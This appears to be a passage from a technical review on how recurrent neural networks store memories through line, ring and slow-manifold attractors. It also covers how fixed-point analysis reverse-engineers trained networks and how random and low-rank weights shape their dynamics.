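MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011) report in *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks* that the eye-position circuit needs weights within 1% of the ideal. In their model, feedback through a synapse lasts about 0.1 seconds. If the feedback is too weak by a fraction ε, the memory decays with a time constant of 0.1/ε seconds, or 10 seconds for a 1% error and 2 seconds for a 5% error.

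In the two-unit example, if each unit inhibits the other with a weight of −0.99 instead of −1, the difference follows dd/dt = −0.01d, and every stored value eventually decays to zero. With a weight of −1.01, the difference grows until one unit falls silent, so the network can store only one bit. Ságodi and colleagues calculate that small random changes to all the weights leave a single fixed point in three quarters of cases and three fixed points, two of them stable, in the other quarter. The chance of keeping the whole line is zero, because that requires an exact relation between the weights. Rings break in similar ways. Random changes to the weights of the six-neuron fly model left between 2 and 12 fixed points.

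Training can bring a network very close to an ideal continuous attractor without making it robust. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes networks built on four reconstructions of the fly's actual wiring and trained to remember a heading. After 40 steps, their heading errors were only 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. The slowest eigenvalue was between 0.991 and 1.044 in every network, but changing all the weights uniformly moved it away from 1 and damaged the memory.

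The brain may solve the fine-tuning problem by continually retuning itself. MacNeil and Eliasmith designed a learning rule that uses the small corrective movements an eye makes after missing its target. In simulations, the rule kept eye position at least as stable as weights calculated in advance did. Animals do adjust this circuit. Khona and Fiete describe experiments in which artificial motion of the visual surroundings changed the strength of its feedback. *Balanced cortical microcircuitry for maintaining information in working memory* proposes a different design, which balances excitation against inhibition with different delays so that drift triggers a correction. Khona and Fiete still list fine-tuning as an open question.

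### What survives a small change

When the weights are −0.99, the sum follows ds/dt = 2 − 1.99s. Most of the fixed points are gone, but the line remains as a slow manifold, now at s ≈ 1.005. States approach it about 200 times faster than they drift along it.

Ságodi and colleagues argue that this is the general rule. They write the changed system as

dx/dt = f(x) + εp(x),

where f has a continuous attractor, p is a disturbance with a maximum size of 1, and ε sets its strength. A theorem that the mathematician Fenichel proved in the 1970s then guarantees, for small enough ε, a manifold of the same shape within a distance of order ε from the old one. It still attracts nearby states, and trajectories stay in it, except possibly at its edges. The speed along it is also of order ε. The theorem requires smooth equations (the two-unit example needs an extra argument), a manifold of finite extent,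 and attraction across the manifold that nowhere becomes too weak.

That last condition can fail. Ságodi and colleagues also built ring networks of ten units with a method that prescribes the dynamics at a few points. When they pushed states out of the plane of the ring by 0.00001, they typically moved farther away.

If the theorem applies, the memory error can be bounded. A state that moves at speed v or less travels at most vt in time t, so the average error is also at most vt. In the example with weights of −0.99, the difference changes by at most about 0.01 per unit of time. After 10 units the error is at most 0.1, and for a stored value of 1 it is 0.095. After 300 units the bound is 3, which is larger than the whole range of possible values and so no longer limits the error. Conversely, if the maximum speed along a slow manifold is v, changing the equations by at most v would produce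 an exact continuous attractor.

*Stability of the Memory Eye Position in a Recurrent Network* (Seung, Lee and colleagues, 2000) had already described an approximate attractor, a line of states with very small drift, in a more realistic model of the eye-position circuit. The later work adds a reason to expect such manifolds and a bound on the error. Tuning is still necessary, because the theorem guarantees the shape of the manifold but not that the drift is slow enough for the task. For example, a network with λ = 0.99 has a slow manifold but still loses most of its memory in 100 steps.

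### What trained networks learn

To see which solutions training finds, Ságodi and colleagues trained recurrent networks to remember a target on a circle or to add up angular velocities. They used simple networks with one of three activation functions, LSTMs, and GRUs (a simpler gated design). The networks had 64, 128 or 256 units, and they trained ten for each combination. All the solutions had a slow manifold of the right shape. Usually it was a ring on which stable and unstable fixed points alternated, but a few networks had slow cycles instead.

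Over the 256 time steps that training covered in the velocity task, the average error stayed within the bound set by the maximum speed on the ring. Later the states settled into the stable fixed points, and the final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. Two networks could therefore perform equally well over those steps and very differently afterwards. A network whose ring had become a slow cycle eventually lost the angle altogether.

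Every solution had an attracting manifold partly because Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the states during training, which penalizes networks that do not correct errors. They also analysed only networks that had learned the velocity task well, and described the manifold in detail for a representative set.

The architecture can make the drift slower. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) studies networks in which pooled activity scales down each unit's response. After these networks were trained on the target task, the maximum speed along their manifolds was between about 0.001 and 0.0001, across different network sizes and random starting weights. At a speed of 0.0001, the bound limits the error to 0.1 after 1,000 units of time.

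### Storing a value in the timing of an oscillation

*Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) proposes limit cycles as an alternative, in which the network's state keeps moving while it holds a continuous value. If an input pushes an oscillating network a tenth of a cycle ahead, the network stays a tenth of a cycle ahead. The Lyapunov exponent along the cycle is zero, as it is along a line attractor, but a small change in the weights only alters the cycle's shape and period. Several independent oscillators can hold several values, up to one for every two units.

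Reading the value is harder, because it is the difference between the oscillation's current phase and the phase it would have had without the input. The network needs a second oscillator with the same period as a reference. If the periods differ by 1%, the two are half a cycle apart after 50 cycles. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this is essentially the fine-tuning problem again. They suggest that fixed physical delays, such as the time a signal takes to cross the brain, could keep the periods equal. Their model of the fly's compass uses two such oscillators and turns their phase difference into a bump of activity that resembles a ring attractor's.

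| Mechanism | After a small change of weights | How long a value lasts | Learning signal over long delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fixed points | They remain | Indefinitely without noise, but only as one of a few values | Vanishes |
| Exact line or ring attractor | It breaks up | Indefinitely without noise | Constant until the weights change |
| Slow manifold | It remains, with a different drift | Until the drift becomes too large | Slowly fades or grows |
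| Oscillators | They remain, with different periods | While the periods match | Persists and varies periodically |

The last column follows from the product of Jacobians that carries the learning signal back in time. The signal survives in directions whose Lyapunov exponent is zero. An exact line attractor has such a direction, but learning changes the weights, which destroys the attractor. The original LSTM avoided this by keeping the cell's self-connection fixed at 1 during training.

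Park and colleagues tested whether oscillations help learning by initializing simple networks and GRUs with pairs of units that oscillate at different frequencies. On two difficult tasks, copying a sequence after a long delay and classifying images from a stream of pixels, only networks initialized this way learned reliably. On two other tasks, they learned faster and reached better results. After training, however, the oscillations had often disappeared. The experiment is therefore evidence that oscillations are a good starting point for learning, but not that trained networks use them to store values. Ságodi and colleagues were also unlikely to find values stored in oscillations, because their networks had a linear output and reading a phase may require a nonlinear one.

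## Finding fixed points inside trained recurrent networks

The weights of a trained network don't show directly whether it contains a line attractor, a few separate memories or neither. Running the network without input and seeing where its states settle finds only attractors. It misses unstable fixed points because the network's state moves away from them. These points matter too, since they can lie on the borders between basins. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) proposed a search that finds both attractors and unstable fixed points, and many later studies of trained recurrent networks use it.

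### Searching for states that barely move

The search relies on a measure of how far one update moves a state. For a network with N units and the update function F, this is

q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²,

where the 0 means that there is no input. At a fixed point q is zero, and everywhere else it is positive. (Sussillo and Barak used an equivalent measure for networks that change continuously in time.) The procedure has four steps:

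1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it visits.
2. Starting from many of these states, lower q by gradient descent. This changes the state and leaves the weights alone.
3. Keep the end points at which q is below a small threshold.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each of these points, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

In the one-unit network h → tanh(2h), q is zero at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. If we run the network from 0.1, the state moves away from zero and ends at 0.96. Gradient descent on q from the same start ends at the unstable fixed point at zero, because the network's updates get smaller in that direction. The updates are largest at about 0.44, and gradient descent reaches 0.96 only from starts above that value.

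The threshold also accepts slow points, which are not exactly fixed. A q of 10⁻⁸ means that a typical unit changes by about 0.0001 per step, which hardly matters over a few hundred steps. At some slow points, q has a local minimum with no fixed point nearby. For example, if the one-unit network receives the steady input of 0.6 that removes its negative attractor, q still has a minimum near −0.74, where each update moves the state by only 0.03. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost, and trajectories slow down as they pass it.

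Near a fixed or slow point h*, a small displacement d changes approximately as

d → [F(h*, 0) − h*] + Jd.

The term in brackets is the leftover motion, which is zero at a fixed point. At a slow point, the Jacobian J describes the dynamics well if d is large enough that Jd is larger than the leftover motion, but small enough that the curvature of F is negligible.

### Eight memories and the saddles between them

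Sussillo and Barak's main example is the 3-bit flip-flop task. The network has three input channels, which are mostly at zero but occasionally deliver a pulse of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs has to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two, so the network must be able to remember any of eight combinations of signs.

They trained a network of 1,000 units on this task, searched from 600 of its states, and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination. Another 16 were saddles, which attract states along some directions and repel them along others. Each of these 16 had one unstable direction. The last two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

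A saddle with one unstable direction can lie on the border between two basins, as zero does in the one-unit network. A state near the saddle moves to one memory or the other, depending on which side of the border it is on. To check that the network switches memories this way, Sussillo and Barak studied the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), gradually raising the strength of the pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle and then crossed to the new memory.

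This kind of test is necessary because a network can have fixed points that it never uses. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) describes a hand-built four-unit network that stores two bits. The network has 25 fixed points, but only the four memories and eight of the saddles take part in switching.

The search also works for continuous memories. In another task, a network of 100 units had to output the average of the last two input pulses, so it needed to store two continuous values. Sussillo and Barak found a surface of slow points with only two true fixed points on it. States drifted along this surface, but too slowly to matter much during a trial of about 30 seconds. The surface is a slow manifold like those that Ságodi and colleagues later found for angles.

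### Using one input and ignoring another

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) used the method to explain how a network can select whichever of two inputs is relevant. They had trained two monkeys to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour of moving coloured dots, depending on a cue. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions, the motion signal was strong even when only colour counted, which suggests that the brain does not filter out the irrelevant feature before it reaches this area.

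To find a possible mechanism, they trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received noisy motion and colour signals and a constant input indicating the context, and it had to output +1 or −1 at the end. They then searched for fixed points with the sensory signals off and the context input on. In each context the network had an approximate line attractor with a stable fixed point at each end, one for each choice. Relevant evidence moved the state along the line. A pulse of irrelevant evidence also moved the state along the line at first, but the network then moved it back.

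The explanation involves two kinds of eigenvector. The ones used so far are right eigenvectors, with Jr = λr. Each has a matching left eigenvector ℓ, with ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ, which measures how much of any displacement belongs to the direction r. If we scale them so that ℓ·r = 1, a displacement d becomes, after k steps,

Jᵏd = Σ_a λ_aᵏ (ℓ_a·d) r_a.

On a line attractor, λ₁ is 1 and the other eigenvalues are smaller, so eventually only (ℓ₁·d) r₁ remains. The right eigenvector r₁ points along the line, and the left eigenvector ℓ₁ determines how far along it the state finally moves. Mante and colleagues call ℓ₁ the selection vector.

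Two units are enough to show the effect. Let a be the position along the line and b the displacement away from it, and suppose the context changes one weight:

motion context: a → a + 0.5b, b → 0.5b
colour context: a → a − 0.5b, b → 0.5b

A motion pulse adds (1, 1) to the state and a colour pulse adds (1, −1), so both push it equally far along the line. In the motion context, the effect of the motion pulse changes to (1.5, 0.5), then (1.75, 0.25), and approaches (2, 0). The effect of the colour pulse shrinks to (0.5, −0.5), then (0.25, −0.25), and approaches (0, 0). The selection vector in this context is (1, 1), and its dot product is 2 with the motion pulse and 0 with the colour pulse. In the colour context, the selection vector is (1, −1) and the results are reversed. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5 in both contexts, so they alone would not distinguish the contexts.

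This explains the trained network, but the brain may work differently. In the network, the sensory signals lasted until the end of the viewing period, while in the monkeys they faded earlier. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to the monkeys' recordings and found two mechanisms that fit equally well. In one, the context changes the recurrent dynamics, and in the other, it slightly changes the inputs. According to *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, existing recordings cannot show which mechanism is correct, and work in rats suggests that the mechanism may vary between individuals.

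### How a network counts favourable and unfavourable words

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a similar line in networks trained on ordinary text. Besides the LSTM described earlier, they trained GRUs, plain recurrent networks and update-gate networks (a design with a single gate) to classify text as favourable or unfavourable. They trained each type on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews. For each combination, they analysed the network that performed best on held-out data. Their detailed figures are for the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews.

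Training confined this network's states mostly to two or three dimensions, whereas the states of an untrained LSTM reading the same reviews varied along many more. The search found about 500 points with q below 10⁻⁸, which lay along a one-dimensional curve. The curve ran in the same direction as the readout weights, which turn the final state into a sentiment prediction, so position along the curve corresponds to how favourable the prediction is.

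They also stopped the input at randomly chosen states and let the network run. The state almost stopped moving within a few steps. This slowing is better evidence for an attractor than the low dimension alone.

Over an average-length review, the slowest direction, with a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, keeps about 84% of the first word's contribution, and the next two keep about 17%.

The left eigenvector shows what a single word contributes. A word with the vector x first changes the state by approximately J_in x, where J_in is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input. The part that lasts is

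s = ℓ₁·(J_in x),

and it moves the state by s along r₁, the direction of the line. After k more words, λ₁ᵏs is left. If "delicious" moves the state by 1, for example, about 0.9 of this movement remains 100 words later. Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated s for 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. Positive and negative words had values of opposite sign, and neutral words had values near zero. This held all along the line, so the network treats "great" in much the same way whether the review has been good or bad so far.

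In this approximation the effects of the words add up and their order hardly matters, so the network roughly counts positive and negative words. A classifier that sees only word counts does almost as well, scoring 93.4% on Yelp against about 95% for the LSTM, and it beat all four recurrent designs on the IMDB reviews. Counting therefore accounts for most of the performance, but it misses the meaning of phrases such as "not good". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, later found that a modifier such as "not" moves the state into an additional set of directions, and that this mechanism operates in addition to the line attractor.

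The linear approximation is good for only one step. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted each next state from the Jacobians at the nearest fixed point, the error was around 10% of the state's size. Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the original LSTM. A linear network trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so linear dynamics are nearly sufficient for this task. The linearized network did poorly because of errors in the approximation.

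The results were nearly the same for the other designs and datasets. One exception was a plain recurrent network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

### More classes, more dimensions

With two classes, the network has to store one number. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) examines networks with more classes. A classifier turns one score per class into probabilities, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. With N classes, only N − 1 independent differences between scores matter, so the fixed points should form a line for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

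They first tested this on an invented language with one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. With three classes, two dimensions accounted for more than 97% of the variance, and the states filled an equilateral triangle. Each evidence word pushed the state towards the corner for its class. With N classes, for N up to ten, N − 1 dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variance. Real news articles on three topics gave a less regular triangle, in which "football" moved the state towards the sports corner.

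Relations between the classes can lower the number of dimensions. Classifying reviews from one to five stars could take four dimensions, or just one if the network only tracked how favourable a review is. Aitken and colleagues found a plane, whose two dimensions correspond roughly to how positive a word is and how strong it is, so one "horrible" has a different effect from several uses of "poor". If a text can have two independent labels, such as two emotions, the network needs a separate total for each, and in the synthetic version of this task the fixed points form a square.

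In these cases, simple word counts for each class predicted the number of dimensions. A strong penalty on large weights during training can reduce that number further.

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling representations through multi-task learning*, prove a related result for networks that answer many questions at once. Their networks receive noisy observations of a hidden point in a plane and have to judge on which side of several lines it lies. The correct probability for each line depends on how far the best estimate of the point is from that line. The distances from two lines that aren't parallel fix a position in the plane, so any network that gives the correct probabilities must contain the coordinates of the estimate. The recurrent networks they trained formed a two-dimensional continuous attractor, although the theorem does not require one.

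### Do networks trained on the same task find the same solution?

The largest comparison is by Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the 3-bit flip-flop, context-dependent integration, and producing a sine wave at a requested frequency. The networks differed in architecture, activation function, size, random starting weights and the penalty on large weights.

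They first compared the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation could align one network's responses with another's. By this measure, networks grouped by design and activation function. A trained network could resemble an untrained one more than it resembled a trained one with a different activation function, so similar activity is weak evidence of a similar mechanism.

The fixed points were much more similar across designs. For the flip-flop task, nudging each network off every fixed point 100 times and recording where the state went gave a map of which points lead to which, and these maps were very similar across designs. In the integration task, all designs had approximate line attractors, but the details varied. Plain networks integrated using a single eigenvalue near 1, whereas gated networks spread the integration over many eigenvalues.

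The comparison required networks with the same number of fixed points, so it excluded flip-flop networks that didn't have the most common number. The excluded networks made up less than 10% of the total, but they are the most likely to have learned other solutions.

*From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) found more variation in networks trained on the flip-flop task. It compares their fixed points with a regular grid in which each bit can be −1, 0 or +1. For three bits, the grid has 27 points, and its eight corners are the memories. Networks trained in the ordinary way had only about 30% of the grid's saddles for two bits and 24% for three. Simplifying and retraining the networks raised these figures to only 55% and 41%. This makes sense because the task requires a stable state for every memory but does not specify the route between them.

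Earlier training can change a network's attractors. In *Implementing inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (Xu and Barak, 2020), networks steered an agent through a small arena where it could see only the neighbouring cells. Xu and Barak first trained some networks to track the agent's position and others to remember which wall it had last touched, and left a third group untrained. They then trained only the output weights on the navigation tasks. The position networks had approximate continuous attractors, the wall networks had four separate slow points, and the third group had no clear structure. Position networks did better when obstacles appeared in random places, and wall networks when the size of the arena changed.

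Networks of the same type can therefore use different attractors for the same task. In this experiment, however, early training had in effect given the networks different tasks first. The evidence that networks share solutions comes from networks that learned one task from random weights, and it is stronger for the memories than for the saddles between them.

### Limits of the method

A network that reads text does not normally receive a long series of zero inputs, so fixed points at zero input describe an artificial condition. This seems harmless for the Yelp LSTM, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues got the same results when they linearized around the average word vector, which was close to zero. But that average does not represent a real word, and in the one-unit network an attractor at zero input can disappear when an input is on.

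If a constant input specifies the task, researchers usually leave that input on while searching for fixed points. Sussillo and Barak did this for a network that produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. Each frequency had its own fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, and the eigenvalues there matched the frequency of the wave. Without the input, these fixed points did not exist. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) also includes the task input in its search for slow points.

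The linear approximation also holds only near the fixed point. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, point out that the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which justifies the approximation, covers only fixed points where no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly 1. An exact line attractor always has an eigenvalue with absolute value 1, so the theorem does not apply to it, although Smith and colleagues note that this has caused no major trouble in practice. A state may also lie between several fixed points, and the method does not specify which one to use.

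Their solution is to train a second model together with the network. At every step, a helper network uses the current state to compute a candidate fixed point, and the second model takes a linear step based on the Jacobians at that point. The linear rule therefore changes as the state moves. The training penalizes candidates that are not fixed points, as well as differences between the model's state and the network's. On the flip-flop and integration tasks, the model reproduced entire trajectories with much less error than the standard method makes when it predicts a single step.

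However, the joint training can change the network. In the flip-flop task, it produced eight marginally stable fixed points, arranged differently from those of an ordinary network, even when Smith and colleagues started from an ordinary trained network's weights. In the integration task, the fixed points changed little. The method therefore accurately describes a network trained to be easy to describe, which may differ from the network a researcher originally wanted to understand.

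Finally, a network can compute something before its state gets close to any fixed point. Consider two units with the updates a → 0.5a + 5b and b → 0.5b. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every disturbance eventually fades, but the eigenvalues alone don't reveal that some disturbances grow first. From the state (0, 1), a takes the values 5, 5, 3.75 and 2.5 over the next four steps, and the network could use this temporary response to produce its output. One of the two mechanisms that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted to the monkey recordings relies on such temporary amplification. Some of the networks that Xu and Barak left without early training also navigated reasonably well. In the one they examined closely, the search found no slow points, and the network relied on a short-lived memory of the last wall.

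The search can also miss limit cycles, because every state on a cycle keeps moving. If the search finds no slow points, the network may still have a memory in another form.

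## How recurrent weights produce low-dimensional activity or chaos

A search for fixed points finds the lines, rings and separate memories inside a trained network, but does not explain how the weights produce them. Theorists can explain this for two simple kinds of weights, those drawn at random and those built from a few vectors. A network trained from random initial weights has a mix of both.

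### Random weights

In 1988, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers studied a network with entirely random connections:

dh_i/dt = −h_i + g Σ_j J_ij tanh(h_j).

Each unit decays on its own and receives input from all the others. The weights J_ij are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/N, and the gain g scales all of them. In a very large network, activity dies out if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1.

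The threshold follows from the eigenvalues of the dynamics near h = 0, where tanh(h) is almost equal to h and the network is nearly linear. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix with this variance fill a disc of radius 1 in the complex plane. The gain stretches the disc to radius g, and the decay term shifts it by −1, so the largest real part is g − 1. This is negative at g = 0.9, so every small disturbance eventually fades, and positive at g = 1.1, so some disturbances grow.

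The one-unit network also leaves zero but then settles, so growth alone does not produce chaos. In the random network, however, the weight from unit i to unit j is independent of the weight from j to i, so Hopfield's energy argument, which needs symmetric weights, does not apply. Sompolinsky and colleagues noted that each unit adds up many nearly independent inputs, so its total input behaves like random noise. The strength and timing of this noise must match those of the fluctuations that the units produce in response to it. In the stable solution above the threshold, each unit's activity gradually loses all correlation with its past.

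*Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (Pazó, 2024) summarizes the known results on this model. Just above the threshold, the largest Lyapunov exponent is about (g − 1)²/2. At g = 1.1 the exponent is 0.005, so a small difference in activity takes about 200 units of time to grow 2.7-fold. The number of unstable fixed points grows roughly as exp((g − 1)²N). The dimension of the chaotic attractor grows in proportion to N, whereas the line and ring attractors of trained networks are one-dimensional.

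The threshold is exact only for infinitely many units. In one network of 1,000 units, Pazó found that zero became unstable at g = 1.006, and that the network oscillated regularly over a small range of g before chaos began. With tanh(x) + tanh³(x) as the activation function instead of tanh(x), chaos is possible from g = 0.866, although zero remains stable up to 1. A chaotic attractor and a stable fixed point can therefore coexist, each with its own basin. At g = 0.92, Pazó scaled down the activity of a chaotic network of 4,000 units. The network returned to chaos if more than about 48% of the activity remained, and otherwise its activity decayed to zero.

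### Weights built from two vectors

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, study weights with a much simpler structure. They take two vectors m and n with one entry per unit and set

J = mnᵀ/N.

This matrix has rank one, which means that its output is always a multiple of m. If x is the vector of total inputs to the units, then

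dx/dt = −x + (1/N) m nᵀtanh(x).

Any part of x perpendicular to m receives no recurrent input, so it shrinks to 37% of its size in each unit of time. Every trajectory therefore approaches the line x = κm, however many units the network has. The number κ gives the position on this line, and at a steady state it satisfies

κ = (1/N) nᵀtanh(κm).

If every entry of m is 1 and every entry of n is 2, the equation becomes κ = 2tanh(κ), with solutions at 0 and about ±1.92. Along the line, κ changes at the rate −κ + 2tanh(κ), so a small displacement from 0 grows and one from ±1.92 shrinks. At κ ≈ 1.92, each unit has an activity of tanh(1.92) ≈ 0.96, the same as in the one-unit network. Because the network has only two stable states, it stores a single bit even if it has a thousand units.

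Unit i has the activity tanh(κm_i), so if the entries of m differ, some units rise, others fall and others barely respond, but κ still determines the activity of every unit. Near κ = 0, the right-hand side of the equation for κ has the slope mᵀn/N, which measures the overlap between m and n. In the networks that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic analyse, two attractors appear when this overlap exceeds 1. When the overlap is just below 1, activity along m fades slowly, with a time constant of 1/(1 − overlap), so a long memory of this kind again requires fine-tuning.

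A constant input vector I adds a second direction, and the steady state becomes x = κm + I. The network amplifies inputs that overlap with n and responds with activity along m. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic use this to design a network that responds to stimulus A but not to stimulus B, by setting n equal to the input pattern for A and m equal to the output weights. Stimulus B is nearly perpendicular to n, so it produces almost no activity along m and no output.

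### Adding random weights or a second rank

Adding a random matrix with gain g to mnᵀ/N first weakens the structured activity, because the random inputs spread the units over steep and flat parts of tanh, which lowers their average response. In the example with κ = 2tanh(κ), random weights with g = 1 reduce κ from 1.92 to about 1.6 in a very large network. Stronger random weights make the activity chaotic. If the random and structured parts have comparable strength, the individual units fluctuate irregularly but κ keeps its sign, so the network can still store its bit. If the random part is much stronger, κ falls to zero and the bit is lost. An external input generally suppresses the chaos.

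With a second pair of vectors, the weights become

J = (m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ)/N,

and the activity without input lies in a plane with coordinates κ₁ and κ₂. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic considered vectors with random Gaussian entries in which m₁ overlaps with n₁ exactly as much as m₂ does with n₂, and there are no other overlaps. No direction in the plane is then special. The steady-state equations determine κ₁² + κ₂² but not the two values separately, so the solutions form a ring. This ring is exact only for infinitely many units. Their simulated networks drifted slowly along it and always ended at one of a few points, much like the trained networks of Ságodi and colleagues.

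Other overlaps produce oscillations. If m₂ overlaps positively with n₁ and m₁ overlaps negatively with n₂, then κ₂ raises κ₁ while κ₁ lowers κ₂. The state then rotates, and it approaches a limit cycle if m₁ also overlaps with n₁ enough to sustain the activity. Two pairs of vectors are therefore enough to produce most of the attractors described so far.

A low-rank description can still miss weights that matter for performance. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) examined networks trained to locate rewards. The low-rank part of the weights accounted for the low-dimensional activity that encoded location. But the networks needed the high-rank part to perform accurately and to generalise to new distributions of speed, because it corrected errors in the encoded location.

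### Why training changes weights in a few directions

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained networks on several neuroscience tasks without restricting their weights, and the weight changes were still close to low-rank matrices. The gradient helps explain this because it is a sum of products δaᵀ, one for each time step, where a is the activity of the units and δ measures how a change in each unit's input would affect the error. Each product has rank one. If the task uses only a few inputs and outputs, a and δ tend to stay within a few directions, so the sum also has low rank.

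The trained matrix is then a random part plus a low-rank change, as in the theory above. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic assume the two parts are independent, but during training, gradients pass through the random weights and can make the change depend on them. In *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, Pellegrino (2023) fitted networks to brain recordings from animals learning a movement task and found that the fitted weights stayed in the same low-dimensional subspace throughout learning.

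Networks with the same dynamics can learn differently. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) analyse a linear network with rank-one weights, one input and one output. Four overlaps between its weight vectors determine its behaviour, while six other quantities, including the lengths of the vectors, affect only how training changes it.

Two networks that behave identically can learn at different speeds. Suppose a network's behaviour depends only on the product ab, so that the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same behaviour. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, so the product changes at a rate proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Ger and Barak constructed two networks with the same activity and output, even under noisy input. When they trained both on the same task,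 one spent a long time on a plateau and the other did not.

### Ghosts and sudden learning

Recurrent networks often make little progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, explain some of these jumps by the formation of ghosts, the slow points that remain after two fixed points merge and vanish. Their definition also requires that a ghost attract states from all directions except the one along which the state slowly passes. Close to the ghost, the motion along that direction follows

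dκ/dt = r + κ².

There are two fixed points if r is negative and none if r is positive. When r is positive, a state that starts at κ = 0 takes time π/(2√r) to escape, which gets longer as r gets smaller.

Dinc and colleagues trained this one-parameter system to output 0 until time T and then 1 until time 2T. For T = 100, the correct value is r = π²/(4T²), or about 0.00025. The loss is how long the output is wrong. If training starts at ten times the correct r, the loss starts at 68. With their learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the equations imply that the loss takes about 1,500 updates to fall to 29 and only about 23 more to come close to zero. The gradient grows as r shrinks, so the loss falls much faster near the end. Since r stays positive throughout, no fixed point appears or disappears.

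A larger learning rate can make training fail. If r falls below a quarter of its correct value, the output does not switch on before the trial ends. Small changes in r then don't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. In this system, that happens at learning rates above about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. This limit is proportional to T⁻⁵, so doubling the delay divides the limit by 32. The zero gradient here has a different cause from the vanishing gradient that Bengio and colleagues described, which comes from the contraction that keeps a memory stable.

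Networks of 100 units with rank-one weights behaved similarly. At a low learning rate, a ghost formed as the loss dropped, and the number of fixed points did not change. At a high learning rate, new fixed points appeared and the network became stuck. Training more ranks or making the output less confident made learning more stable. In harder tasks, networks combined fixed points with ghosts. A rank-two network that had to report one of two cues after a delay improved in two jumps. It first acquired an attractor for each answer but responded too early, then acquired two ghosts that delayed the responses.

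In *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025) found similar changes in networks that had to remember two numbers and add them. In one network, the slow points rearranged within a few epochs (passes through the training data) around epoch 120, just before accuracy jumped. In another, an early rearrangement at epoch 800 did not immediately improve accuracy, which jumped only around epoch 2,500. The timing suggests that the slow points matter, but Haputhanthri and colleagues note that it does not by itself explain why performance improves.

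The learning rate can also affect which mechanism a network learns. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained rank-two networks to delay a response. Low learning rates tended to produce slow manifolds, and higher ones limit cycles. One network changed from a slow manifold to a limit cycle during training. Both mechanisms gave the right output during the trial, but afterwards the networks with slow manifolds settled, while those with limit cycles repeated the sequence. A recording that ends with the trial may therefore not be enough to distinguish the two. Requiring the network to be silent for 30 milliseconds after its response made limit cycles more common, so a small change in the task may also affect which mechanism a network learns.

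### Linear recurrences have no separate memories

Many newer recurrent language models use an update that is linear in the state, because this lets hardware process a whole sequence in parallel during training. State-space models such as Mamba belong to this family. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) writes the update in a form equivalent to

h(t+1) = A(x)h(t) + b(x),

where the current input x determines both the matrix A and the added vector b. Nonlinear functions act between the layers but not inside this update.

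If the input stays constant, A and b are constant too. If all eigenvalues of A have absolute values below 1, the layer has exactly one fixed point, h* = (I − A)⁻¹b, where I is the identity matrix. The distance from it follows

h(t) − h* = Aᵗ(h(0) − h*),

so every starting state leads to the same place, as in any contractive network. For example, h → 0.9h + 1 always ends at 10. A contracting linear layer therefore cannot hold one of several memories under a constant input, and it cannot be chaotic either.

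Stacking such layers does not change this. Once the first layer settles, the second receives an almost constant input and settles too, and so on through the stack. This argument applies only when the input comes from outside the model. When a language model takes its own output as input, the feedback loop includes the nonlinear parts, and several attractors become possible again.

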